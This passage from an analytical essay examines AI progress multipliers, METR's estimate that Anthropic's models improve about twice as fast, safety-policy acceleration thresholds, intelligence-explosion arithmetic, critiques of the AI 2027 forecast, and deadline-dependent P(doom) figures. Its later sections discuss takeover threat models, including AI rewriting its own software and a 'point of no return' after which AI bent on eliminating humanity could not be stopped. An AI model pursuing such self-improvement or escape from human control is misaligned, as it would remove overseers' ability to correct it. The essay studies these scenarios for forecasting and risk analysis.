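The answers themselves may also be wrong. *wunan's Shortform* quotes an earlier set of self-reports with a median of 2 and a mean above 3, which shows how much a few high answers can raise an average. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers, participants thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, so they overrated their speed by a factor of roughly 1.5. In February 2026, METR warned of a bias in the other direction. Between 30% and 50% of developers were holding back tasks they didn't want to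 do without AI, so later trials probably missed the tasks where AI helps most.

In May 2026, METR reviewed how Anthropic had used such a survey in its February risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative and overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research long before automating all of it. METR still accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6, but because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

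### METR's measurement of Anthropic's pace

Measuring the models directly avoids converting people's impressions into a pace of progress. For its November 2026 assessment, METR placed staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, where they reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, measured on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores rose by about 15 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025 and have risen by about 29 points a year since then, which is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

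Some accounts changed the baseline. Cotra compares the past year with the twelve months before it, which leaves out the first seven months of METR's baseline. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is working twice as quickly as "a year ago", but the faster period had already begun a year before the assessment. Taken literally, this would put Anthropic at nearly four times its pace of 2024 and early 2025.

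Where the fast period starts can matter even more. In its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a speed-up of 1.86 if the trend bends at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 if it bends at Opus 4.6, which came only two months before Mythos Preview. The higher figure came from annualising a single jump. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

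METR had access to more models, including unreleased ones. Mowshowitz notes that these raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could still support a single jump followed by the old pace. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits quite well. Only the slope matters for forecasting, since nobody can rely on another jump.

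The table gives the calendar time for ten years of progress at the old pace, supposing that each multiplier stays constant.

| Estimate | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's central estimate | 1.9 | 5.3 years |
| Bottom of its confidence interval | 1.5 | 6.7 years |
| Top of its confidence interval | 2.8 | 3.6 years |
| dprkay's slope after a jump | 1.63 | 6.1 years |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 7.1 years |

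METR suggests two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow baseline probably doesn't explain most of the change, because Anthropic's scores followed a nearly straight line until Mythos Preview. It is still a reasonable worry, since reasoning models arrived midway through METR's baseline period and sped up progress across the industry.

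METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, meaning 80% of the increase in pace rather than of all progress. With a multiplier of 1.9, the increase is 0.9 and AI's share of it is about 0.7, so without AI's help Anthropic would still be moving at around 1.2 times its old pace. METR thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

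Tadepalli points to a different quantity, the computing power that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers get more done has a strong reason to give them more computing power. Allowing for that increase, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, so without AI, Anthropic would still be moving at 1.45 times its old pace or faster. This weakens the 80% figure but doesn't refute it, since Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

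In every analysis METR tried, Anthropic's models have been improving faster on benchmarks, though the lowest speed-up factor is only 1.1. The claim that "AI progress is twice as fast" is less well supported, because it extends a result for one company to the whole field, and METR is uncertain how benchmark scores relate to abilities outside well-specified tasks.

### Acceleration thresholds in company policies

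AI companies have used these speed-ups in their safety policies to set the levels at which they expect to need stronger precautions. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way to meet the threshold for automated research is to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress. Anthropic defines this as two baseline years of progress in one year, and gives the example of effective compute growing by a factor of 81 a year instead of 9. Doubling the growth factor from 9 to 18 would give only 1.3 baseline years of progress in a year.

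An earlier wording referred to compressing two years of "2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in aggregate AI capabilities, because readers could have taken the phrase to mean researchers' productivity. By Cotra's estimate, the productivity reading would have set the threshold at an uplift of 2 instead of 10.

OpenAI set a higher multiplier in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. One way for a model to reach the "critical" level of self-improvement is to produce a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies a baseline of about 20 weeks. The lower "high" level uses a different measure, which a model meets by helping each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would, relative to 2024.

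| | Anthropic, earlier wording | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025, "critical" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Baseline | 2018–2024 | Both the pace Anthropic would expect and the fastest extended pace it has observed, without significant AI contributions | 2024 |
| Whose progress | AI in general | Aggregate AI capabilities | One generation of models |
| How long | One year | No minimum for the faster pace | Several months |

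Anthropic's current baseline, the "fastest extended pace", has to cover at least three generations of models, so one unusually good release can't raise it. It also has to count fast periods that had nothing to do with automation. On Epoch AI's public index, for example, the frontier sped up from 6 to 14 points a year when reasoning models arrived. Against a baseline of 6, that change in how companies train models would already count as more than a doubling. Anthropic also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, as opposed to more staff or more computing power. Tadepalli's objection applies directly to this condition.

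The July 2026 policy sets no minimum length for the faster pace. It requires only that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. A short burst could therefore meet the threshold if Anthropic expected it to last, whereas under OpenAI's wording it would have to last for months first.

The dispute over whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold by the summer of 2026 was about a very small difference. In its public August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic conceded the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. At that pace, two years of progress take less than six days longer than a year, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty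 in any of these estimates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not in its view meet the threshold. The next day, in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it told investors that the company had now met it. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The two statements are compatible because the policy treats "observe" and "expect" as alternative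 ways to meet the threshold.

It makes sense to let a forecast trigger precautions, because by the time a benchmark trend shows a doubling, the research behind it is already done. But as Zinner points out, the filing doesn't name the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or its date. The statement is sufficient for Anthropic's own policy, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic's progress has already doubled. Cotra argues from METR's report that the threshold has been crossed in any case. METR's public data give a central estimate of 1.9 and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so they don't settle whether it has.

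### Extrapolating from the fraction of the way to human level

Treating progress as time can also make AI look too far away. Between 2012 and 2017 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers he knew how far their subfields had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years, and they typically answered 5% to 10%. At 5% per 20 years, reaching human-level ability takes 400 years in total, with 380 remaining. AI Impacts calculated 372 years from the full set of answers.

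The calculation assumes that each calendar year brings the same fraction of progress, so the multiplier stays at 1. But 44% of the researchers in Hanson's sample said progress was accelerating, as did 67% in a larger survey in 2016. The fraction completed is also a poor guide to the time left when something grows exponentially. A dollar that earns 10% a year takes 217 years to become a billion dollars, a tenth of the way to ten billion, and the remaining nine-tenths take only 24 years.

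A well-known reply applies "the same pace" to computing power. In the 20 years before the survey, the amount available to AI researchers grew by a factor of about 1,000. Continuing at that pace for 372 years, or 18.6 periods of 20 years, would multiply computing power by 1,000<sup>18.6</sup>, or about 10<sup>56</sup>. A more careful version, in which computing becomes ten times cheaper every 7.7 years and spending grows with the world economy, still gives a factor of more than 10<sup>53</sup>. Starting from GPT-3, that growth leads to a training run of over 10<sup>76</sup> FLOP, compared with Cotra's estimate of 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. The reply's conclusion is that AI cannot need so much more computation than evolution did, since evolution produced human intelligence.

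This refutes the estimate that 372 years of progress remain at the old rate of growth in computing power, but it doesn't provide a better date. Computing power can't grow by a factor of 10<sup>56</sup> within known physical limits, and if growth stopped early, the remaining progress might take more than 372 calendar years. The reply also assumes that computing power drives progress. Someone who thinks a shortage of ideas limits progress could accept the absurd total and call it irrelevant. Hanson could not easily make that objection, because he had suggested elsewhere that better hardware makes most better algorithms possible.

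The reply has much less force against shorter estimates. Among researchers with at least 20 years in their subfield, the 2016 survey's estimate was 142 years, which implies about 10<sup>21</sup> times more computing power and a training run still larger than the evolution estimate. The estimate among all respondents was 36 years, and the same calculation then gives a factor of 250,000, which is not absurd.

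Growth in computing power since 2012 shows that inputs can grow much faster in some calendar years than in others. From AlexNet in 2012 to Grok 4 in 2025, the largest training runs grew by a factor of about a billion, or 1,000 three times over. At the field's earlier rate, that growth would have taken 60 years instead of 13, so the multiplier is 4.6. This comparison is rough, because the largest training run is only part of the computing power that researchers use. If each factor of 1,000 had still brought AI only 5% of the way to human level, AI would have advanced by 15 percentage points since 2012. It seems to have advanced much further, since models can now finish a work week's worth of programming, so the later factors of 1,000 probably brought more progress than the earlier ones.

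## Feedback loops and what sets their speed

If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the progress multiplier will keep rising. Arguments about how far this loop could go often use a pure number, such as the return on research effort. A pure number can show whether growth speeds up or slows down, but not how soon anything happens, because it has no unit of time.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces the subject with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A chain reaction dies out if its multiplication factor *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, is below 1, and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite had a *k* of 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled about every 1,156 generations (ln(2)/ln(1.0006)).

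How long that takes depends on the length of a generation. About 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed because they came from the later breakdown of fission products. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. They stretched the average generation to about a tenth of a second, so the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky writes that if the immediate, or "prompt", neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi shut the reaction down after 28 minutes, or 14 doublings. With the same *k*, the faster pile would have completed those doublings in 1.4 seconds.

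A change in *k* can also change which generation time matters. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a hypothetical in which an unforeseen effect raised *k* from 1.0006 to 1.02 as the reaction grew. The prompt neutrons could then have sustained growth without the delayed ones, and the doubling time would have dropped from two minutes to about four milliseconds.

Yudkowsky uses *k* to label three views of self-improving AI, though he says that the reactor is not meant as an argument by analogy. The AI could fizzle (*k* below 1), grow steadily like an economy (*k* slightly above 1), or explode ("prompt" *k* well above 1). "Prompt" refers to timing and means that an AI can reinvest its gains quickly, for example by rewriting its own software, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky gives 2.3 as a typical *k* for a nuclear explosion. If each generation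 took a year, even that *k* would mean doubling only every ten months.

### Blow-up time

With a fixed *k*, growth is exponential. Many arguments about AI predict something faster, in which the growth rate itself rises as AI improves. A simple equation for this is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1+*e*</sup> / *T*

where *A* is the level of AI, set to 1 today, *e* is the strength of the feedback and *T* is a length of time. Since *A* is 1 today, the continuous growth rate today is 1/*T*. If *e* is zero, the rate stays there and growth is exponential. If *e* is positive, the rate rises with *A*, and if *e* is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last.

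To solve the equation for a positive *e*, collect the terms in *A* on one side and add up the changes from 1 to *A*:

(1 − *A*<sup>−*e*</sup>) / *e* = *t* / *T*

As *A* grows without limit, *A*<sup>−*e*</sup> shrinks to zero. *A* therefore becomes infinite after a finite time,

*t* = *T* / *e*

This is the blow-up time, and this kind of growth is called hyperbolic. When *e* is 0.5, the blow-up comes after 4 months if *T* is 2 months, and after 40 years if *T* is 20 years. Switching from years to months changes the number for *T* but not for *e*, because only *T* is measured in units of time.

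Another way to find the blow-up time is to add up the doubling times. Each doubling takes *b* = 2<sup>−*e*</sup> times as long as the one before, so if the first takes *d*, all of them together take *d*/(1 − *b*). Since no real quantity becomes infinite, the result is the latest date at which the equation could still be true, not a forecast of an event.

### What the return to software research measures

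A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves its own algorithms while the supply of chips stays the same. Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that such a loop is plausible once AI can do all the work of AI research. They focused on the return to software research, *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates, because each doubling of total effort more than doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run.

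If software efficiency *A* is proportional to past effort raised to the power *r* (the return), and new effort arrives in proportion to *A*, then *e* = 1 − 1/*r* in the growth law. That gives *b* = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>, the formula in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a model of how AI could automate AI research. The table shows how long a thousandfold gain, or ten doublings, takes for several values of *r*. The AI Futures Project used 2.77 and 1.56 in its earlier work on the scenario *AI 2027*, and 0.79 matches the central case of its newer model.

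| Return *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a month | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.77 | 0.64 | 2.8 months | 2.8 years |
| 1.56 | 0.78 | 4.2 months | 4.2 years |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 8.7 months | 8.7 years |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 11.8 months | 11.8 years |
| 0.79 | 1.21 | 27 months | 27 years |

The length of the first doubling can matter much more to the speed of a software explosion than whether *r* is above or below 1, which debates often focus on. Over ten doublings, raising *r* from 0.95 to 1.05 shortens the total time by only about a quarter, while lengthening the first doubling from a month to a year makes it twelve times longer. Software that improves at a slowing pace (*r* = 0.95) but first doubles in a month therefore reaches a thousandfold gain long before software that improves at a quickening pace (*r*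 = 1.05) but takes a year to double for the first time. Even with an infinite *r*, the date of the blow-up would depend on the first doubling time. As *r* grows, *b* approaches 0.5, so the blow-up time never falls below twice the first doubling time.

Evidence on the return is weak. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, and says that past estimates relied on flawed data and models. The standard approach compares growth in research inputs, such as the number of researchers, with growth in software efficiency. But if part of that efficiency growth came from using more computing power, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, this approach overstates how much came from research. In the earlier illustration, allowing for scale reduced yearly algorithmic gains from a factor of 3 to a factor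 of 1.7. That cuts the continuous growth rate by about half, which would lower a return of 1.5 to 0.72, so progress would decelerate instead of accelerating.

The published estimates also don't amount to several independent measurements. Davidson and Houlden (2025) write in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. The AI Futures Project instead estimated how quickly AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In its central case, with better taste as the only source of progress, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Doublings get shorter in 38% of its simulations.

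To turn a return into a date, a forecaster needs at least three more things: when AI takes over the research, how fast progress is at that point, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden add the last two. Suppose software efficiency triples every year, which means doubling every 7.6 months, and automation initially makes progress ten times as fast. The first doubling then takes 23 days. With a return of 1.56, the blow-up time is about three and a half months, compared with almost three years without the initial speed-up. Both periods start when AI takes over the research.

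So the argument for a software intelligence explosion supports the claim that one is possible, but it isn't enough on its own to show that an explosion would take months or that one will come soon.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

The best-known forecast with a blow-up time underlies *AI 2027*, in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would first have a "superhuman coder". They defined this as AI that does the coding work of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human research engineer. One of their two methods extended METR's trend in time horizons, starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

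Lifland gave 45% probability to exponential growth and 45% to a "superexponential" curve, on which "each successive doubling takes 10% less time". Jurkovic gave 50% and 40%. On that curve *b* is 0.9, so the doublings together take

*d* (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = *d* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*d*

Infinitely many doublings therefore take ten times as long as the first doubling. The table shows how many months it takes for the horizon to become infinite at this rate of shortening and at two others.

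| First doubling | Each takes 5% less time | Each takes 10% less time | Each takes 15% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 80 | 40 | 27 |
| 4.5 months | 90 | 45 | 30 |
| 7 months | 140 | 70 | 47 |

With the 4.5-month doubling time that Lifland and Jurkovic chose, the curve becomes infinite at the end of 2028. Using METR's long-run doubling time of seven months would have moved the date to early 2031.

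*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the physicist who blogs as titotal, pointed out that the starting horizon has no effect on the blow-up date. AI that started with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach any threshold, even a trillion years, before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in the middle of 2026. But the median moved to 2035, because about half of the simulations used exponential growth, where the starting point matters.

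The threshold hardly matters either. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, about ten doublings from 15 minutes, while Lifland thought it would need 10 years, about 16 doublings. The higher threshold adds 28 months with exponential growth, but less than 8 on the superexponential curve, because the later doublings take so little time. The two forecasters could therefore differ by a factor of 80 on the required horizon and still agree closely on the date.

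In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and colleagues replied that the doubling time depends on AI's level of ability, not on the calendar date. If today's AI had a much shorter horizon, they would assume a longer initial doubling time, one that shrank to 4.5 months by the time the horizon reached 15 minutes. If the horizon started at 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would have to take about 16 years and the blow-up would be 163 years away.

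This answers the nanosecond example, but it confirms that the date comes from two inputs, the 4.5 months and the 10%. The original model included no uncertainty in the 10% and had little justification for it. A graph in the scenario used 15% instead. titotal also showed that two curves with three adjustable numbers each fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

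### Why horizons might grow faster than exponentially

Lifland and colleagues conceded that they had underdeveloped their case for the superexponential curve, but concluded that they should have given the curve more weight. Their main argument is that AI which outperforms people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. If such AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They also argue that very long tasks depend on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should be easier than doubling it from one minute to two.

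titotal replied in advance to the idea of an infinite horizon, calling it unreasonable because it would mean a task that takes a person forever. That objection misses the definition, which only requires AI to match people on every task that people can finish. The conclusion is still weaker than the model needs. Growth that has to exceed an exponential eventually could stay close to one for years, a possibility that Lifland and colleagues call conceivable but unlikely.

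Lifland's own intuitions show that the argument only loosely constrains the rate. Comparing the difficulty of moving from one hour to four hours with that of moving from one week to four weeks implied a *b* of 0.93, while comparing weeks with years implied 0.7. The time until the blow-up is 14 times the length of the first doubling if *b* is 0.93, but only 3.3 times that length if *b* is 0.7.

### The "intermediate speedups" formula

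The model also assumed that AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. It measured the distance in "2024 months", the progress made in a month at the 2024 pace, and divided by a rising multiplier to get calendar time. For software, the multiplier rose from *m*<sub>0</sub> at the start to *m*<sub>f</sub> at the superhuman coder. After a fraction *x* of the distance, it was

*m*<sub>0</sub> (*m*<sub>f</sub> / *m*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*x*</sup>

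With Lifland's central values of 1.1 and 8.5, the multiplier at the halfway point was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. The model then averaged this with a multiplier of 1 for computing power, which gave an overall pace of 2.03.

titotal tested the formula by running it backwards. It implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. The multiplier it gave for 2022 was well below 1. That makes no sense for a multiplier whose baseline is research without AI, since it would mean that researchers were once slower than they would have been with no AI at all.

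The cause was a programming error. Lifland had meant to subtract 1 from the multiplier, leaving only the help from AI, then apply the formula and add the 1 back. Calculated that way, the halfway value is 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, and the overall pace is 1.43 instead of 2.03. Correcting the error moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. It also made the superexponential curve fit past time horizons better, which the AI Futures Project attributed largely to luck. The exponential curve fit the earliest time horizons worse after the correction.

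After all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus some smaller ones of the team's own, Lifland's median for this method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Under the corrected model, 2027 is still a plausible year but no longer the central estimate.

### One parameter and 22 years

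The AI Futures Model replaced this forecast at the end of December 2025. It predicts an "automated coder" (AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff), and it measures each doubling of the time horizon by the effective compute it requires instead of by calendar time. In the model, a doubling therefore takes longer if growth in computing power slows.

The new model put the arrival of the superhuman coder in December 2031, with every input at its central value. The old model had put it in January 2027 with superexponential growth and September 2028 with exponential growth. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of the five years between the January 2027 date and the new one to smaller effects from AI that only partly automates research. It attributed about a year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and updated estimates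 of other inputs.

The forecast still depended on *b*, which the model calls the "doubling difficulty growth factor". According to METR, changing this parameter alone can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Under the formula, the time until the blow-up is 10 times the length of the first doubling if *b* is 0.90, 12.5 times at the new central value of 0.92, and 25 times at 0.96. If *b* is 1, the blow-up never comes. A few time horizons with wide error bars aren't enough to tell such close values apart.

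The length of the first doubling matters about as much as the feedback. Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the project, found that removing the feedback, by replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one, delayed the forecast for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Using the recent doubling time of about four months brought the exponential forecast forward to 2030, reversing four of those five years.

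A model can forecast early automation without an infinite time horizon. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, leaves out time horizons and uses 8 parameters instead of 33. The share of research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it. Time enters the model through the growth rates of software efficiency, which initially grows fivefold a year, and computing power, which grows by a factor of 2.6 a year until 2029. The median date for 99% automation is 2032, and setting the difficulty of finding new improvements near the top of its range delays it only to 2034. Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses, so the result is more a check on the structure of the AI Futures Model than new evidence about the date.

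The forecasters have since moved away from time horizons too. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that the method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs or how strongly the trend curves upwards. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They track the doubling time of the uplift minus 1, so zero means no help and a rise in uplift from 1.1 to 1.2 counts as a doubling.

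In November 2026, METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before changed the forecast again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which would make human researchers unnecessary, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months later in the story of *AI 2027*.

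This is better evidence than a fitted curve because it measures how strong the feedback already is. But the 1.7 figure depends on METR's tentative 80% guess, and it drops below 1.45 if Tadepalli is right that AI's share is under half. A single measurement of the present pace, even an accurate one, also doesn't show how quickly that pace is rising. The update supports a shorter forecast, but not 2027 specifically.

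### A population curve that became infinite in November 2026

Three weeks before this was written, a much older blow-up date passed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted an equation to estimates of world population over the past two thousand years:

*N* = 1.79 × 10<sup>11</sup> / (2026.87 − *t*)<sup>0.99</sup>

Here *t* is the year, and the population *N* becomes infinite at *t* = 2026.87, or Friday 13 November 2026. This corresponds to an *e* of about 1.01 in the growth law, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. The reasoning behind the formula was that population and technology form a feedback loop, in which more people produce more technology and technology supports more people.

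The population on that day was a little over 8 billion. But the curve had looked plausible for decades. For 1990, thirty years after publication, it gives 5.0 billion people, and the actual population was even higher, at about 5.3 billion. The failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate. By 1990 the equation required growth of 2.7% a year, while the actual rate had peaked at just over 2% in the 1960s and fallen to about 1.8%. Anyone checking a superexponential forecast should therefore compare growth rates or successive doubling times, as well as checking whether the latest point lies near the curve.

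The failure shows that a good fit over two thousand years doesn't guarantee that a feedback loop will continue. It doesn't show that the loop never existed, or that AI progress can't accelerate. Population growth slowed because people began to have fewer children, even though technology could have supported more. AI research could meet its own obstacle, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, but we can't tell whether it will from a population curve. A slowdown might also come late. If the loop stopped after ten more doublings, that would pose no mathematical problem, and the growth before then could still transform the world.

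### Two meanings of "slow takeoff"

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A "slow" takeoff can mean one that lasts a long time or one that begins a long time from now. The first is a duration and the second is a date, and neither implies the other.

Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever sustained. The definition includes no starting date, so a slow takeoff could begin next year or next century. If two people agree on when superintelligence will arrive, the one who expects a slow takeoff must expect the upheaval to start sooner.

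"Gradual" is relative to the competing views. Yudkowsky attributes the steady-growth view roughly to Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy would come to double anywhere from once a month to once a year. That counts as the gradual view in this debate, although doubling every month would multiply the economy by 4,096 in a year.

A stated duration also needs a defined start and end. Kwa measures takeoff from the superhuman AI researcher, while the AI Futures Project often starts earlier, at the automated coder. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within one year and a 60% chance within three. Someone who measures from the superhuman AI researcher could expect the same events on the same dates and still report a faster takeoff.

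A multiplier on the pace of progress can change both when a takeoff starts and how long it lasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. They calculated that at 65%, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. It would start later and last longer than in the scenario, but still take less than two years. The later claim that reality is five months ahead of *AI 2027* is compatible with this, because it compares only how much AI is speeding up research, not the whole set of predictions.

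A takeoff that starts late could still be fast. In the AI Futures Model, early takeoffs are more likely to be fast. Among simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten more sharply than in the central case of the *AI 2027* model, compared with about 17% of all simulations. Kokotajlo doubts that this pattern holds in reality. If automation comes late, companies will have far more computing power by then, and the first AI able to do the research could use all of it at once. Even with decades to prepare, people would then have very little time to react.

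## Giving a probability of catastrophe a deadline

A person's P(doom), or probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, depends on the deadline. The later a takeoff starts, the less it affects a forecast for the next ten years, however dangerous it may be. People who state a P(doom) may mean the chance of a catastrophe by a certain date, the chance that one ever happens, or the chance that one happens if somebody builds advanced AI.

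The same beliefs give different probabilities of catastrophe depending on the deadline and on whether the probability assumes that advanced AI arrives. Suppose someone thinks that advanced AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrives, and that it has a 30% chance of arriving by 2035, 80% by 2100 and 90% ever. The probability of a catastrophe is then about 6% by 2035, 16% by 2100, 18% ever, and 20% if advanced AI arrives. A headline could give any of these four numbers as the person's P(doom).

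### Sorting published estimates

Estimates of the same event over the same period are easy to compare. In October 2026 Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Hubinger's "more than 10%" covers almost the same ten years. Turner's figure is equivalent to a constant hazard of 4.1% a year, nearly four times the lower bound for Hubinger's.

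Scott Alexander's main estimate has a condition instead of a deadline. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines a "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to eliminate humanity, assuming that companies keep up their current efforts on safety. If those AIs don't want to, Alexander gives a 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's potential, which brings the total chance of either outcome to 44%.

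Converting the 20% into a dated figure requires Alexander's other forecasts. Alexander gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034 and a 50% chance that the point of no return follows within ten years. If the two delays are independent, Alexander's full set of percentages implies very roughly one chance in five that AI passes the point of no return by the end of 2036, and a 70% chance by 2100. The 20% then becomes about 4% by 2036 and 14% by 2100.

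Forecasting panels usually state a deadline. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a median of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. In May and June 2026, the institute asked another panel about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of this by 2100 as 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030 and 2% if it progresses slowly, so these figures depend on the pace of AI progress as well as the deadline.

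Some of the best-known estimates are quoted with too little detail to sort by deadline or condition. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's 99% with Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero, but gives no deadline or condition for either. The two certainly disagree, but the numbers alone don't prove it, because the same person could believe there is a 99% chance of catastrophe eventually and almost no chance before 2030.

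| Estimate | Event | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, more than 10% | AI kills all humans | By September 2036 |
| Turner, one in three | AI kills humanity | By October 2036 |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament, 3% | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | By 2100 |
| Toby Ord, 10% | AI destroys humanity's long-term potential | By 2120 |
| AI researchers in a 2023 survey, median 5% | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Ever |
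| Alexander, 20% | The AIs want to eliminate humanity | If AI passes the point of no return |
| Experts on the 2026 panel, 10% | More than 10% of people die within five years | By 2100, if AI progress is rapid |
| Yampolskiy, 99% | Existential catastrophe | Can't tell |
| LeCun, effectively zero | Existential catastrophe | Can't tell |

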